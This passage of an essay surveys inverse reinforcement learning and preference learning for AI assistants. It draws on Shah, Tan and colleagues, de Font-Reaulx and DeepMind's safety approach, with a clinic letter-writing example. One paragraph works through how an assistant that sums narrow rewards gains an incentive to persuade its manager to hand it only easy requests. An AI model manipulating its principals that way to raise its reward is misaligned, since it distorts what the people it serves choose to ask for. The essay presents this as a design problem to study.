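He also pointed out that IRL needs to know what else the agent could have done. Suppose someone applied it to evolution, treating evolution as the agent. If evolution could choose only between small mutations, it would seem to be pursuing reproductive success. If it could have designed any animal from scratch, the same record would look baffling, because evolution took millions of years to produce humans. A clinician's options for one letter are fairly easy to list, but it is much harder to say what all of humanity could have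 done instead.

Shah therefore recommended IRL for producing decent behaviour in the short term, such as a household robot that learns not to break vases. He also thought it might be worth trying IRL to learn how people want machines to infer their preferences. The weakness of this position is that short-term help can have long-term effects. A template that the clinic adopts this week may shape what patients expect from letters for ten years, so even a narrow assistant needs some way to recognise decisions that are hard to undo.

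Two years later, Filan (2020) asked Shah how an AI system might handle a request to design a city. Shah imagined it reading books on city design, looking at what earlier planners had done, surveying future residents and regularly checking its plans with the person who asked. Filan suggested that perhaps a fifth of this would be watching people do the task and inferring their aims. Shah said he had meant "much less than one fifth". This was an offhand guess about one kind of task, but he explained that watching a single person doesn't reveal what makes a good city.

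Christiano also doubts that IRL could design a city, but his reason is that the system would lack a good model of the planners' mistakes. Better psychology might provide that model, but it wouldn't solve Shah's problem, because the planners' behaviour doesn't show what future residents want. Surveys might solve only Shah's problem.

Neither of them rejects the general idea of inferring what people want. Christiano called building systems that infer users' preferences and help satisfy them "a particularly promising angle" on AI safety, because researchers can test such systems now and see where they fail. He thought IRL might become part of a larger solution. His doubts apply most strongly to a system that has to identify people's mistakes from their behaviour alone, whereas the clinic's assistant can also ask questions.

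Shah illustrated the kind of help he had in mind with his own newsletter. He remarked that it should have a nicer design, and two colleagues took on the work. They sent him their plan from time to time, he approved it, and he ended up with a design he liked. They didn't have to infer a reward function from his past behaviour, although they must have had some idea of his taste.

Shah now leads work on alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. In an interview that Wiblin recorded in December 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that ordinary alignment techniques would probably prevent a catastrophe. He had first worried about how people would oversee models whose arguments they can't follow, and he didn't think success with current models was much evidence about that. This problem differs from the one IRL addresses, because the manager may know exactly what she wants and still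 be unable to tell whether the assistant has done it.

### Standards for a role

Tan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems. A reward function puts every outcome on one scale, so it assumes that people can say how much of one value they would give up for another. They usually can when they buy groceries or plan a trip. For such tasks, Tan and colleagues accept reward learning, including IRL and RLHF, as long as the system's reach is also limited. But the manager may be unable to say how much of a dying patient's peace of mind to give up for his right to know.

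Combining many narrow reward functions can give an assistant a reason to influence what people ask for. Suppose an assistant earns 9 for a letter about a sprained ankle and 5 for one about heart failure, and it adds up its rewards over all its work. Ten requests, half of each kind, earn it 70. If it persuades the manager to give it only ankle letters, it earns 90. It has this incentive even if both rewards correctly describe good letters. Tan and colleagues suggest building systems that compare outcomes only within a given sequence of requests and have no preference between sequences. They admit that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

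They propose that the people affected by an AI system negotiate standards suited to its role, and that the system follow them. Self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should do what a good human assistant does, which includes not presuming to know what people want, leaving hard choices to them and refusing to harm others. Negotiated standards can also protect a minority. Most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but copyright holders could have a veto. At the clinic, patients could have a veto over letters they can't read, no matter how many doctors like those letters.

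According to Tan and colleagues, RLHF already works partly in this way. Developers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would enjoy it themselves. The raters' comparisons are therefore evidence about a standard, though developers call them preferences.

People may never agree on the standards. Tan and colleagues reply that systems could follow norms that people *would* agree to, that people can use separate systems where the effects on others are small, and that norms are easier to agree on than a single scale for all outcomes. The last point is persuasive, but the first brings back much of the original problem, because someone has to infer what people would agree to from what they say and do.

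The standards of a role also don't settle what someone wants from a vague task. They require the assistant to respect the manager's wishes and not to confuse patients, but they don't establish whether she wants an extra half page. Tan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences. Their argument against ambitious value learning still allows for using IRL to find out what one user wants from one task.

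### Inferring values from other values

People have many preferences that they never get a chance to act on. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never had to run away from one, so his behaviour contains no evidence of this preference. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one either, because a scorpion threatens other things that nearly everyone values, such as health.

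de Font-Reaulx argues that machines should make the same kind of inference. People value many outcomes only as a means to others. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want the flu. An IRL system might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and learn nothing about her attitude to the flu. He proposes a formula that separates the two:

V(o) = r(o) + sum of Impact(o, x)

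V(o) is the total value of an outcome o to the person, and r(o) is how much she values it for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of another outcome x, according to her beliefs.

Suppose a doctor explains why she stopped a medicine only because she doesn't want the family doctor to restart it. She values a restart at −100 and no restart at 0, and she puts the risk at 2% with an explanation and 12% without one. Then

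Impact = (0.02 × −100) − (0.12 × −100) = 10

If a new records system blocks most restarts, the risk is 2% with or without the explanation, so its impact is 0. The assistant can predict that she will no longer care about the explanation, even though it has never seen her use the new system. An assistant that had learned only a reward of 10 for each explanation would keep writing them.

The criticism of IRL is partly fair. An IRL system with a model of what each action leads to can treat a vaccine as a means, and de Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning has the tools for this. But behaviour often doesn't show whether someone values a thing as a means or for its own sake, just as it couldn't show whether a clinician values a checked letter or only a sent one. His own method has the same problem when it infers the reasons behind an action. The doctor may explain the stopped medicine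 to protect the patient, to comply with the guidance or to avoid a complaint, and the new records system changes only the first reason.

The method also depends on what the person believes. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help someone smoke if he wants to only because he thinks smoking is harmless. The paper offers an argument and a formula but no experiments. Language models already make similar inferences based on their training text. For example, GIFT inferred the purpose "pack art supplies" from a packed paintbrush. An assistant could therefore try the idea without a formal model of anyone's values.

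### What developers use

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains how a developer might choose between training signals. If a program can check the result, the outcome of that check can be the reward. Otherwise, developers can start with demonstrations, but these are fairly expensive and don't show how one answer compares with another, so developers also use RLHF. When answers are hard to judge, another model can point out mistakes to the raters, or use a written list of principles to criticise and revise the answers.

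| Evidence | Usual role in training | Is it IRL? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | The model copies them | Only implicitly |
| Comparisons | A reward model learns from them | Yes, on the broad definition |
| Written principles | A model criticises and revises answers | No |
| Rubrics | A judge model scores answers | No |
| Automatic checks | Correct results earn the reward | No |

Under the stricter definition, IRL means inferring an explicit reward from demonstrations, and none of these steps does that. Wiliński and colleagues describe the same division in 2026, with demonstrations used mainly for copying and rewards coming from comparisons and automatic checks. Google DeepMind doesn't say in its description how much of the training depends on each source, so the description neither confirms nor refutes Shah's guess.

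Google DeepMind's plans for dealing with biased raters do use an idea from IRL. Raters may prefer longer answers, especially when tired, and a reward model will learn that preference. DeepMind suggests avoiding situations where people are badly biased, or correcting the bias by working backwards from their ratings with a model of how people judge. An ambitious version would learn that model from data, as Shah and colleagues tried to do on their simulated grids.

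Outside chatbots, IRL does have a very large application in Google Maps, but planning a route is a narrow task.

### Weak method or expensive data?

Developers seldom infer rewards from demonstrations, perhaps because the method isn't worth much, or perhaps because the data cost too much. Sun and van der Schaar favour the second explanation. They think comparisons are popular largely because they are easy to collect in bulk, and that demonstrations and written critiques can often provide richer information, particularly for personal or open-ended tasks.

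Suppose a doctor needs three minutes to compare two letters and thirty to write one. In fifty hours, she could make 1,000 comparisons or write 100 letters. Having her write letters is worthwhile only if the system learns at least as much from each one as from ten comparisons.

Experiments suggest that models can learn more from demonstrations than they do by copying them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* used IRL to train a reward model, starting from a version of Mistral 7B that had already learned to copy a set of chatbot conversations. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can recognise the better of two answers, the IRL reward model scored higher than both the reward implicit in the copying model and a model trained with SPIN, another method of learning from demonstrations. RARO's results also suggest that copying misses something. But these are small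 models, and a method that does better than copying may still do worse than other kinds of training, as RARO did when compared with training that used an automatic checker.

Another reason to prefer other evidence is that some jobs are too large for anyone to demonstrate. Google DeepMind's example is a contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. A second model could pick out a few suspicious lines for a lawyer to judge, but a demonstration would mean writing the whole contract. Filan made a simpler point to Shah: he had got good video-conferencing software without first showing anyone how to relay video. Shah replied that the better comparison was a camera that watches someone's daily life and infers what she cares about.

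The clinic's situation is closer to that of Shah's camera than to that of a developer on a budget. It already has thousands of letters and edits, and reading them takes none of the manager's time, whereas every question does, so developers' habits are poor evidence about what the clinic should do. But its clinicians weren't trying to teach anyone when they wrote those letters, so someone would have to find out what they knew at the time, how rushed they were and what the software allowed them to change.
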